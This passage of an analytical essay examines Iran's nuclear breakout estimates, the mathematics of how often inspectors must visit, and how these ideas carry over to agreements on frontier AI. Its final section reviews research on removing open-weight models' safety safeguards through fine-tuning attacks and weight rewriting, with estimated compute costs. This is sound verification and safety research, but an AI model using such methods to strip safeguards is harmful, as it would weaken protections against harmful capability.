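| No enriched stock | 5,360 | 4,550 | 14.1 months |
| Stock of 600 kg | 3,470 | 4,550 | 9.1 months |
| Stock of 1,240 kg | 1,460 | 4,550 | 3.8 months |
| 300 kg enriched to 5% | 3,900 | 4,550 | 10.3 months |
| 300 kg enriched to 20% | 215 | 4,550 | 17 days |
| 300 kg enriched to 60% | 36 | 4,550 | 3 days |

Doubling the number of centrifuges would halve breakout time, while doubling the stock of low-enriched uranium would cut it by only about a fifth. The stock matters much more once it reaches roughly 1,240 kg, because Iran could then make enough material for a bomb from the stock alone and skip the long first stage of enriching natural uranium. Albright and Burkhard put this threshold at about 1,250 kg for uranium enriched to 3.5%.

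Enrichment level has the largest effect on breakout time. With the same machines and the same 300 kg of stock, the time falls from nearly a year at 3.67% to less than three weeks at 20%. Finished AI weights resemble the 20% stock because most of the work of training them was completed in pre-training.

The shortest times in the table are the least reliable, because the ideal formula ignores losses in real plants. Before the deal took effect, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s installed and 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, for which the formula gives a breakout time of about a month. Albright and Burkhard correct for broken machines, inefficient cascades and the several stages Iran would use, and calculate 2.2 months, in line with the official estimate of two to three months. They warn that ideal calculations seriously underestimate Iran's breakout time. The table is more useful for comparing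 the limits than for forecasting breakout times.

### Disputes over the one-year figure

The Institute's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months for the day in January 2016 when the limits took effect, close to the official estimate of twelve. The Institute assumes that Iran would start reinstalling the IR-1s it had removed, at two cascades a month. In an ideal plant, this would shorten the time from 11.6 months to about nine, but the Institute's corrections for inefficiency lengthen it again.

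The Institute gets a shorter time by assuming that Iran would also reinstall its IR-2ms, about 1,000 machines that the deal required it to put into storage. Albright and Burkhard estimate a breakout time of seven to eight months if Iran reinstalled them within three months of starting. A simple calculation gives 7.8 months if the extra machines run from the end of the third month. Albright and Burkhard also report that US Department of Energy officials privately acknowledged leaving the IR-2ms out of the official estimate, but that the deal's supporters did not welcome public discussion of the omission.

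The IAEA would have been watching the stored machines, as NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal* notes, so it would probably have noticed their removal quickly. That would have shortened the detection delay but not slowed the reinstallation. The Institute's assumption later gained some support when Iran put a cascade of IR-2ms back into service soon after it began breaching the deal in July 2019. One cascade at a pilot plant doesn't prove that Iran could have installed six in three months. But a breakout estimate is supposed to be a realistic worst case, so seven to eight months looks easier to defend than twelve.

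The difference matters because breakout time has to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it. If sanctions and other pressure needed six months to work, a twelve-month breakout time would leave six months for detection, while a breakout time of seven and a half months would leave six weeks.

Analysts also disagreed about how long breakout time would stay at one year. The Arms Control Association wrote that limits on advanced centrifuges would hold Iran's total enrichment capacity steady through the deal's thirteenth year. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would have fallen to four months by then. The Institute's estimate is more credible because it had seen Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment, which the Associated Press had obtained.

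### The secret-site objection

Critics also argued that the one-year figure was based on a route to a bomb that Iran was unlikely to take. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities (a "sneak-out") than race to enrich uranium at inspected plants.

The deal's defenders replied that a secret plant needs centrifuges and uranium, which Iran would have to obtain without anyone noticing. The agreement therefore extended monitoring to the supply chain. The Luxembourg Forum, an international group that works to prevent nuclear catastrophe, lists IAEA surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, parts of the centrifuge's spinning assembly. Inspectors could also demand access to undeclared sites. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), IAEA and U.S. officials said before and after the deal took effect that they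 were confident they could detect a breakout.

Estimates of breakout time at a secret plant differ mainly because they assume different starting material. According to Defense One, a breakout that used only secret sites would take much longer than one at the known plants. Albright and Burkhard estimate 3.1 months for a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, but they assume that Iran supplies it with enough low-enriched uranium from elsewhere. The deal capped the declared stock at 300 kg, well below what that plant would need, and inspectors would have noticed if the stock disappeared. With only natural uranium, the same centrifuges would take about six months by the ideal formula.

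A secret plant with good machines could thus have been faster than the declared plant under its limits. The deal did little to slow such a plant, and relied on detecting it while Iran was still building and equipping it. Detection had a gap from the start, because monitoring a workshop only shows what it makes after the monitoring begins. Before the deal, Iran had prepared space for about 3,000 IR-2ms and installed only about 1,000, and Albright and Burkhard note that neither the deal nor the IAEA ever established how many more it had made.

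### Breakout time after 2018

By February 2020, less than two years after the United States announced its withdrawal from the deal, Iran had 1,510 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, five times the cap, and was enriching to 4.5%. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. Part of the range came from uncertainty about whether the usable stock's average enrichment was closer to 3.5% or 4.5%, even though inspectors were still weighing the stock.

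Iran then enriched uranium to 20% and 60%, and estimates of its breakout time fell, as the table above suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official's March 2022 estimate of as little as one week and the Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 assessment of "probably less than one week." *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reports the Institute's September 2023 estimate of 12 days.

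American officials expected that returning to the old limits would no longer restore the full year of breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* attributes this to lasting gains, including Iran's experience of making and running advanced centrifuges. Iran's engineers would keep that experience even if an agreement removed the machines and shipped out the uranium.

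Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Such frequent visits could have kept the detection delay at declared plants to a day or two. But the breakout time was less than a week, so hardly any response except military force could have come in time.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Institute estimated that the strikes had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the plants they hit, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

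The strikes also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

In June 2026 the two presidents signed a memorandum that provided for settling what would happen to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later President Trump declared the memorandum over, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

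### An estimate without a measured stock

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, sets out the agency's estimate of what Iran had on 13 June 2025. The total in hexafluoride form was 9,040.5 kg of uranium:

- 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2%
- 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5%
- 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%
- 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%

The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% and estimated the rest. It could not provide the stock's current size, composition or location. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because since February 2021 it had not seen the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. The supply-chain monitoring that addressed the objection about secret sites had therefore lapsed more than four years before the bombing.

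The IAEA's latest report, of 13 November 2026, repeats the quantities from June 2025, which The Business Times gives as 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. IAEA director general Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of the material, more than a year earlier. By the time of the report, inspectors had been unable to check the 60% enriched stock for seventeen months, compared with the IAEA's timeliness goal of one month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium.

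Evidence from outside the sites is somewhat reassuring. The Arms Control Association thinks most of the 60% uranium is probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan, and wrote in 2026 that nothing suggested Iran was trying to recover it. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Grossi said in October he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. If Iran has to dig out the uranium and build a new plant, a breakout could take many months.

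But a small plant might be enough. By the ideal formula, enriching about 50 kg of the 60% uranium into one bomb's worth takes about 60 SWU. A single cascade of 170 IR-2ms could do that in roughly five weeks, whereas the deal's negotiators had to worry about thousands of machines. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Breakout could take about five weeks or more than a year, depending on whether Iran can reach the uranium and has one working cascade.

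Published estimates don't show all of this uncertainty. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, an online summary and a weak source, reports an American estimate of nine to twelve months. That estimate includes the time to build a usable device, which the negotiators' definition left out, so it doesn't indicate a return to their one-year breakout time.

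An estimate of five weeks or one year would also start from the day Iran started a breakout, and inspectors can no longer tell whether it has. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance at Isfahan on commercial satellite images. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency says it cannot rule out a diversion, which is different from having evidence of one. Its board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, nearly fifteen months after inspectors lost access to the stock.

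## How a clock becomes an inspection frequency

To turn the inequality D + R < B into a schedule, inspectors have to express the detection delay D in terms of their visits. The result depends most on whether a violator can predict those visits.

### Visits at fixed intervals

Suppose inspectors visit every T months and need a further time A to analyse samples and agree on a finding. A violator who knows the calendar will start just after a visit. The next visit comes T later and the finding A after that, so the longest possible detection delay is T + A. Inspection gives warning in time only if

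T + A + R < B, or T < B − R − A.

The Iran nuclear deal aimed for a breakout time of one year. If governments need six months to respond and inspectors need one month for analysis, visits must be less than five months apart, so three evenly spaced visits a year would be enough. Plutonium oxide that a state can convert in three weeks requires much more frequent visits. Even if governments could respond within two weeks and the analysis took two days, visits would have to be less than five days apart. If governments needed more than three weeks to respond, no interval would be short enough.

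If inspections on a fixed schedule are even slightly too far apart, a violator who starts at the right moment runs no risk of being caught in time. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's warning that the operator of a centrifuge plant could understate its capacity and enrich undeclared uranium after the inspectors leave from their monthly visit. When six countries worked out inspection procedures for such plants in the early 1980s, they included an element of surprise to deter operators from making highly enriched uranium between routine inspections.

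### Visits at unpredictable times

Suppose instead that the inspectors draw lots each morning, with the same small chance of a visit every day, and that the visits average m a month. Let w be the response window, B − R (less the analysis time, if that is long). To find the chance that at least one visit falls within the window, divide it into n short steps. The chance of a visit in any one step is mw/n, so the chance of no visit in any of them is (1 − mw/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw). If every visit finds the violation, the chance of a finding in time is therefore

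1 − e^(−mw).

For a 95% chance, e^(−mw) must be 0.05, so mw must be ln 20, or about 3. The required rate is therefore about 3/w, which means three visits a year for a twelve-month window and three a month for a one-month window.

A fixed schedule would need only slightly more than one visit per window, so making visits unpredictable roughly triples the number needed. Random visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps, and the extra visits make those gaps rare. The violator then has no safe day to start, because a visit yesterday doesn't make one tomorrow any less likely. With fixed monthly visits, a state that can convert plutonium in a week can start the day after one and be certain to finish before the next. If the same number of visits came at random, it would face a 21% chance of an inspection during that week. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three visits a week.

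Fixed visits are therefore the better choice when inspectors can keep the interval shorter than the window, and random visits are better when they can't. True randomness is hard to arrange, though. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, point out that a facility may not grant access at every randomly chosen time, such as "Sunday at 2:17 a.m." Inspectors can draw lots among working days instead, but then a fast violator can use the weekend, knowing that no inspection will take place.

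### When a visit misses the violation

Suppose each visit has only a chance p of finding a violation that is under way. Successful visits then arrive at the rate pm, and the chance of a finding in time falls to

1 − e^(−pmw).

If each visit succeeds with probability p, the frequency of visits needed for 95% detection rises to about 3/(pw), where w is the length of the window, so inspectors who miss half the time have to come twice as often. When visits follow a fixed schedule, the chance of detection depends on how many fall within the window. If there are n, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one half, four visits give just under 94% and five give about 97%.

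The table shows the number of visits a year for at least 95% detection. It ignores analysis time.

| Response window | Fixed visits, none miss | Fixed visits, half miss | Random visits, none miss | Random visits, half miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 month | 12 | 60 | 36 | 72 |
| 1 week | 52 | 260 | 156 | 312 |

These figures assume that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. That is reasonable if inspectors weigh a random sample of cans and happen to choose the wrong ones, but not if they are looking in the wrong building. The IAEA's early focus on declared facilities had this weakness, and Baker reports that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Each visit to a declared facility had a p close to zero for detecting a hidden plant, so more visits would have made almost no difference.

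Inspectors can often raise p by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but this causes more false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger note that reducing false alarms generally increases misses, and that the chance of a miss approaches one as the chance of a false alarm approaches zero. More frequent visits also produce more false alarms. If each visit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 14% with three visits and about 84% with 36. Inspectors have little time to resolve each alarm when the window is short.

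### Inspection games

The calculations above assume the violator plans around the inspectors. Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks an operator who may have reasons to break the rules and would try to hide any violation. In *Interim Inspection*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) consider brief visits between more exhaustive ones. Because brief visits strain travel budgets and staff, Avenhaus and Canty look for the schedule that minimizes the expected time to detection with the visits available.

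Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish "playing for time", in which the inspector tries to detect a violation as early as possible, from "critical time" games, in which the inspector wins by detecting the violation within a set period and otherwise loses. They trace the critical-time approach to the IAEA's conversion time.

The two aims can favour different schedules. Suppose inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year and can make one visit in between. If they always visit at the end of June, a violator who starts just after an inspection has six months before detection. They could instead choose the date at random from the first 7.6 months of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. (At a fraction t of the year, the probability density is 1/(1 − t).) The average delay is then 4.4 months for a violation that starts at any time in that period, and less for one that starts later.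 This cuts the expected delay by about a quarter without extra visits. But if the response window is just over six months, the fixed schedule always detects violations in time, while the random visit comes in time for only about 69% of violations that start in January. Inspectors who must detect violations within that window should therefore prefer the fixed date.

The random date also works only if the violator has to commit to a plan at the start of the year. An operator that can see inspectors arrive can wait for the single visit and start the violation the next day, which leaves it at least 4.4 months until the annual inventory. Drawing lots each day avoids this problem, because another visit is always possible.

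### Detection and deterrence

A schedule for detecting violations depends only on what Avenhaus and Krieger call technical parameters, such as the chance that a visit succeeds. To work out whether the schedule will deter anyone, inspectors also need "political parameters", which describe what the violator stands to gain or lose.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two rival states to pause frontier AI development. Either state can secretly break the pause, and findings about a violation arrive unpredictably at an average rate m. If a finding arrives within the response window, the other state restarts its own programme and the two race. If not, the violator gets the full benefit of its head start.

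In Gan's illustrative example, a state values continued compliance at 2.5, a successful violation at 3.2 and a race at 1.0. Compared with complying, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. The gamble breaks even when the chance of a finding in time is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. Setting 1 − e^(−mw) equal to or above that chance gives Gan's condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383.

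The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat. With a window of twelve months, the condition requires one finding every 31 months on average, about an eighth of the rate needed for 95% detection. (Gan's m counts findings, so if half the visits miss, inspectors need twice as many visits.)

At this threshold, a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Meeting the condition can deter a government from choosing to cheat, but it doesn't stop one that has already decided to. Similarly, if ticket inspectors check one journey in ten, a fine of more than ten fares can deter a passenger who weighs the odds, but nine in ten people who travel without a ticket will still get away with it. A 68% success rate would be alarming for an agreement meant to prevent a single disastrous violation if there were any real chance that a government had misjudged the odds or valued a successful violation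 more than the inspectors thought.

The 32% also depends heavily on payoffs that nobody has measured. Gan calculates them from the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he says that no evidence guides those values. If a successful violation were worth 10 instead of 3.2, and everything else stayed the same, deterrence would require an 83% chance of detection. Gan also assumes that findings are always true and public, which rules out the false alarms discussed above, and that governments care only about the average outcome of a gamble.

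The other state must also be willing to respond. In the example, it prefers a race (worth 1.0) to waiting while its rival advances (worth 0.6). But Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario behind his model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leading state would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

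Despite these weaknesses, negotiators may have to settle for deterrence because more monitoring would be expensive. Each state in Gan's example gains 1.5 from cooperating and will not pay more than that for monitoring. At his assumed price, 1.5 buys one finding every 18 months on average, or a 49% chance of detection within a twelve-month window. Raising that chance to 95% would cost more than four times what either state gains. The price is illustrative too, but the example shows that governments could agree to enough monitoring to deter each other but not enough to catch most violations.

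Deterrence also requires the would-be violator to know roughly how likely detection is. *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, examines games in which inspectors announce their strategy in advance. Inspectors can publish the average rate of visits while keeping the dates secret. Inspection may also make cheating less rewarding, and *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) analyzes this effect along with the chance of detection. For instance, a state that has to hide its work may be limited to a smaller, slower plant.

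### After detection

The response time R is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on politics. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND. He argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

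Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation to what it was before the agreement from measures that also punish the violator. He expected restoration alone to be a weak deterrent, because a government might reason that it would gain if its cheating succeeded and be no worse off if it failed. He summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

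In Gan's model, too, if a finding leaves the violator no worse off than compliance would have, only certain detection removes the temptation to cheat. The response in his example, a return to racing, is restorative, and it deters only because he assumes that both states much prefer the pause to the race. A government that saw little benefit in the agreement would have little to lose from its collapse.

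Iklé also doubted that governments would respond firmly. The injured country might not want to risk other policies over a violation that had already happened, and he thought world opinion faded too quickly to be of much use. Roberts adds that allies may be hard to persuade. The Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and he writes that many friendly governments came to distrust American evidence. In treaties with many members, some governments may see no reason to act, as when Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations and East Asian states in Iraq's.

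R therefore has to include the time needed to convince other governments, agree on a response, and let the response take effect. R may have no upper limit. The IAEA's board took nearly fifteen months to refer Iran to the Security Council, and a referral is only a step towards a response. More frequent inspections can't shorten such delays, but governments might shorten them by agreeing beforehand how to respond to particular findings.

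Albert Wohlstetter, another American strategist, argued in the 1970s that warning could come too late even if inspectors detected every violation immediately. The rules allowed a state without nuclear weapons to stockpile separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for civil use, so it could come within days of a bomb without breaking them. He proposed restricting access to these materials, because inspecting them more often would not provide timely warning.

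Here, B starts with the first prohibited act, so a stricter rule can lengthen it. If a state is allowed to hold separated plutonium, the clock starts when the state diverts it and may run for only a week. If separating plutonium is prohibited, the clock starts earlier, so other governments have longer to respond. The Iran deal's enrichment cap worked this way, because enriching uranium beyond 3.67% became a violation long before the uranium was usable in a weapon.

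### Four conditions for a usable clock

Inspectors can base a schedule on a clock only if they know how long it runs and that length stays roughly the same between visits. The clock must also run longer than the response time and start with an event they can detect.

A rough estimate of the clock may not be enough to set the inspection schedule, because the schedule depends on the difference between B and R. In Iran's case, a six-month response would leave a window of six months on the official twelve-month estimate of breakout time, but only about six weeks on Albright and Burkhard's estimate of seven to eight months. To have a 95% chance of detection with random visits, inspectors would have to come about six times a year on the official estimate and 24 times a year on the shorter one. A 1.6-fold difference in estimated breakout time thus produces a fourfold difference in inspection frequency.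 A cautious inspector would use the shorter estimate, even though it requires more visits.

The IAEA's conversion times have the advantage of being stable. Iran's breakout time, by contrast, fell from about a year to less than a week, so an inspection schedule based on the first figure would have been useless by the end. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks even while both states comply, because they keep acquiring computing power. Inspectors who rely on a clock that can change have to check for violations and also remeasure the clock before it has shortened much.

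If the response takes at least as long as the breakout, there is no window and neither formula gives a workable schedule. The deterrence threshold also fails, because ξ/w grows without limit as w approaches zero. Gan counts only findings that arrive within the window, but a late finding could still deter a government that fears later punishment. Inspectors might then base the schedule on how long the evidence lasts or how soon other governments need proof, rather than on the clock.

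The start of a violation has to leave a trace that inspectors can recognise. Missing cans of nuclear material do, but a secret centrifuge plant leaves no trace at the declared plant, so the clock may be running while every scheduled visit finds nothing wrong. Inspectors also need an unbroken record to compare their findings with, and they have lost that in Iran. If evidence of a violation appears only after a lag, inspectors have to subtract the lag from the time available before calculating how often to visit.

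## How long it takes to remove a model's safeguards

Inspectors need to know how long it takes to remove a model's safeguards before they can base a schedule on it. The IAEA works out conversion times, the nuclear counterpart, from chemistry and metalwork, but there is no agreed table of safeguard-removal times. The evidence comes from researchers who attack open-weight models to test their protections, and they usually count in training steps, not hours.

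### Counting updates to a threshold

Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps, also called updates. In each one, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use the number of updates as a clock. They define an attack's hitting time as the number of updates it needs to bring the model's error on the attacker's task down to a stated threshold:

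τ(A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε.

Here θ_t is the set of weights after t updates, L is the average error on the attacker's examples, and ε is the threshold. A is the attack, and its description must include which weights the attacker may change and how large each adjustment is. E is the average over random factors, such as the order of the examples. An attack that never reaches the threshold has an infinite hitting time.

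One attack's hitting time is a poor measure of a model's resistance, because another attack may be faster. Rosati and colleagues therefore take the minimum hitting time over a specified class of attacks. If one attack in the class needs 5,000 updates and another needs 50, the minimum is 50. They start counting after any preparation of the weights and say that a guarantee about the computation an attack needs must state the computation used for that preparation separately. They also allow for a limit on how much usefulness the model may lose.

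An inspector needs hours, not updates. The natural extension is to multiply each attack's hitting time by s(A), the time one of its updates takes on the actor's hardware:

safeguard-removal time = the minimum of τ(A) × s(A) over all attacks A in the class.

An attack with fewer updates can take longer than one with more, because one update may cover four short questions and another may cover sixteen long passages. For the same reason, update counts from different studies are hard to compare. The number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) is a better guide to the work involved.

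An experiment can set an upper limit on the minimum time needed to remove a model's safeguards, but not a lower limit. If an attack succeeds in an hour, the minimum on that hardware is at most an hour. If an attack runs for a day and fails, a different one might still succeed in ten minutes. The IAEA has less of this difficulty, because the chemistry of plutonium limits how fast anyone can turn it into metal, and specialists understand that chemistry well.

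### What a standard has to specify

Two laboratories could attack the same model and report very different removal times without either making a mistake. A standard for measuring removal time would have to settle at least six choices. The table compares them with the assumptions behind conversion time.

| Choice | IAEA's assumption | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any state, whatever the agency knows of its abilities | The developer or its government, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
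| Data in hand | The state has already tested its processes | The actor has already collected its training examples |
| Hardware | All the necessary plants exist | A stated number and type of chips |
| Test of harm | Metal weapon components made from one significant quantity | A stated score on a named test of harmful capability |
| Usefulness retained | The significant quantity allows for manufacturing losses | A maximum drop on a test of general ability |
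| Preparation | Not counted | Not counted, if the standard follows the IAEA |

The IAEA's assumptions about the actor, the hardware and preparation are easy to copy, but its test of harm is much harder. Critics dispute whether 8 kg of plutonium is the right threshold, but they agree on the unit. AI researchers choose from many tests that measure different things. Some measure whether a model complies with harmful requests and others measure its knowledge of the relevant science, so a model could fail one kind and pass the other.

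The estimated removal time also depends on how much usefulness the model is allowed to lose. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that when they tuned an attack purely to maximise harmful answers, the score of one model with eight billion weights fell from 59% to 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The model would agree to almost anything but had lost much of the competence that made its help useful. Counting such an attack as a success would make the estimate too short. But allowing no loss at all would make it too long, since a violator might accept a slightly worse model.

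Leaving out preparation makes a large difference because attackers have to search for settings that work. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. If each trial takes an hour and the actor runs them one after another, the total is 40 hours with the search included, rather than one. A developer can rehearse even more easily than a state with nuclear material, because it can copy the model perfectly. Practising on the copy might break the agreement, but it would leave the inspected file unchanged.

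### Models trained to refuse

Earlier studies had each used their own attacks and scores, so Hossain and colleagues wanted to give the field a common test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each pairing of attack and model, they kept the settings that produced the most harmful answers and lowered the model's score on the general test by no more than 10%. They graded answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

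For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a developer could damage them by accident. The hardened models did little better than the others. The best of them reduced the worst score by 0.12, but hardening had already cut its general test score from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model no longer answered in the required format.

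The team also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did much better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. One defence, tuned for those limits, cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned defence left a score of at least 0.82. A removal time measured against a restricted attacker, such as a customer of a monitored fine-tuning service, would therefore be a badly misleading estimate for a developer who has the weights.

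Larger models were no harder to alter in the few tests that Hossain and colleagues ran, which covered only one or two attacks per model. After fine-tuning on 64 examples, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

These scores measure how far an attacker can weaken the safeguards, but not how quickly. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstand only several hundred. Inventors have less reason to search hard for attacks that beat their own methods, so the outside testers' figure is the safer basis for a standard.

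### Models that never learned the subject

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, which helps to explain why so little fine-tuning undoes that training. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

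The team measured knowledge with a public set of questions about biology that is related to such weapons but not itself dangerous. They set aside questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. In the harder of their two formats, where the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the most strictly filtered model scored 24%, about the same as guessing. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

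The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training for the whole run, more than ten times as long as earlier protections, which had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the protections the team had added to other models after training.

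O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so the demonstrated resistance falls far short of the ideal of making an attacker train the model again. But the attack failed, so it does not show how much more training would have been needed.

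Filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it into the prompt. Combining filtering with a further protection blocked this, but no defence they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A filtered model could therefore have a long removal time on a closed-book test and a short one on an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model which needs the passage may give an attacker little extra help, since a person who can find the passage can also read it.

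The models were also small and less capable than other open models of their size, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions. The tests covered only one subject. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to do better than theirs, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### The 2026 challenge to the filtering result

Rosati and colleagues tried such an attack on the same models. It relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers, much as 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 give the same product, but one set can learn much faster than another when fine-tuned. They rewrote the filtered model into a faster-learning version, which took one pass through part of the weights and no extra training or data. They also rewrote the unfiltered model into a slower-learning version. Then they fine-tuned each for 293 updates on questions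 from the biology benchmark and kept 100 other questions for testing.

| Model | Score on the questions it trained on | Score on the 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model looked about as resistant as the filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported comes from how the weights happen to be written, and that filtering may do little or nothing to slow an attacker.

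That conclusion goes further than the evidence. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. Each figure is an average of three runs, and with only 100 questions a score can easily move five points by chance. The pool of 1,273 questions also included the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had set aside as guessable, so part of the gain may come from getting better at multiple-choice tests. A run of 293 short updates also can't show what would happen over 10,000 long ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs.

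The challenge still matters for measuring removal time, because an easy change that no test of the model's answers could detect may decide whether the safeguard passes or fails. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 53% on the full benchmark. If a standard counted filtering as defeated once a model did as well as one that had never been filtered, the rewritten model's 54% after 293 updates would roughly meet it, while the released model's 45% would not.

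Rosati and colleagues found a bigger effect in a much smaller language model from which they had tried to erase a skill. In a single run, rewriting the model's weights without changing its answers cut the number of updates needed to recover the skill from 280 to 25, which shows that the time can fall by a factor of eleven.

They also prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. In their simplest example, a model multiplies its input, which is either 1 or −1, by one adjustable number, a. The harmful task is to repeat the input. A developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the task. One update of the right size changes a to 1, and the model then does the task perfectly. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that a model with no trace of a skill is not necessarily slow to learn it.

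An inspector can't work out how long it takes to remove a model's safeguards by prompting it, however thoroughly. Someone has to try removing them from a copy of the weights, and the result holds only for the methods they tried. The IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001, but the estimate for an AI model could drop as soon as somebody publishes a faster method.

### From steps to hours

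A common approximation for the computing that training requires is

operations = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The calculation below applies this to the longest test of the filtered models. It is arithmetic, not a measurement.

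1. Training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations.
2. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip needs about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours.
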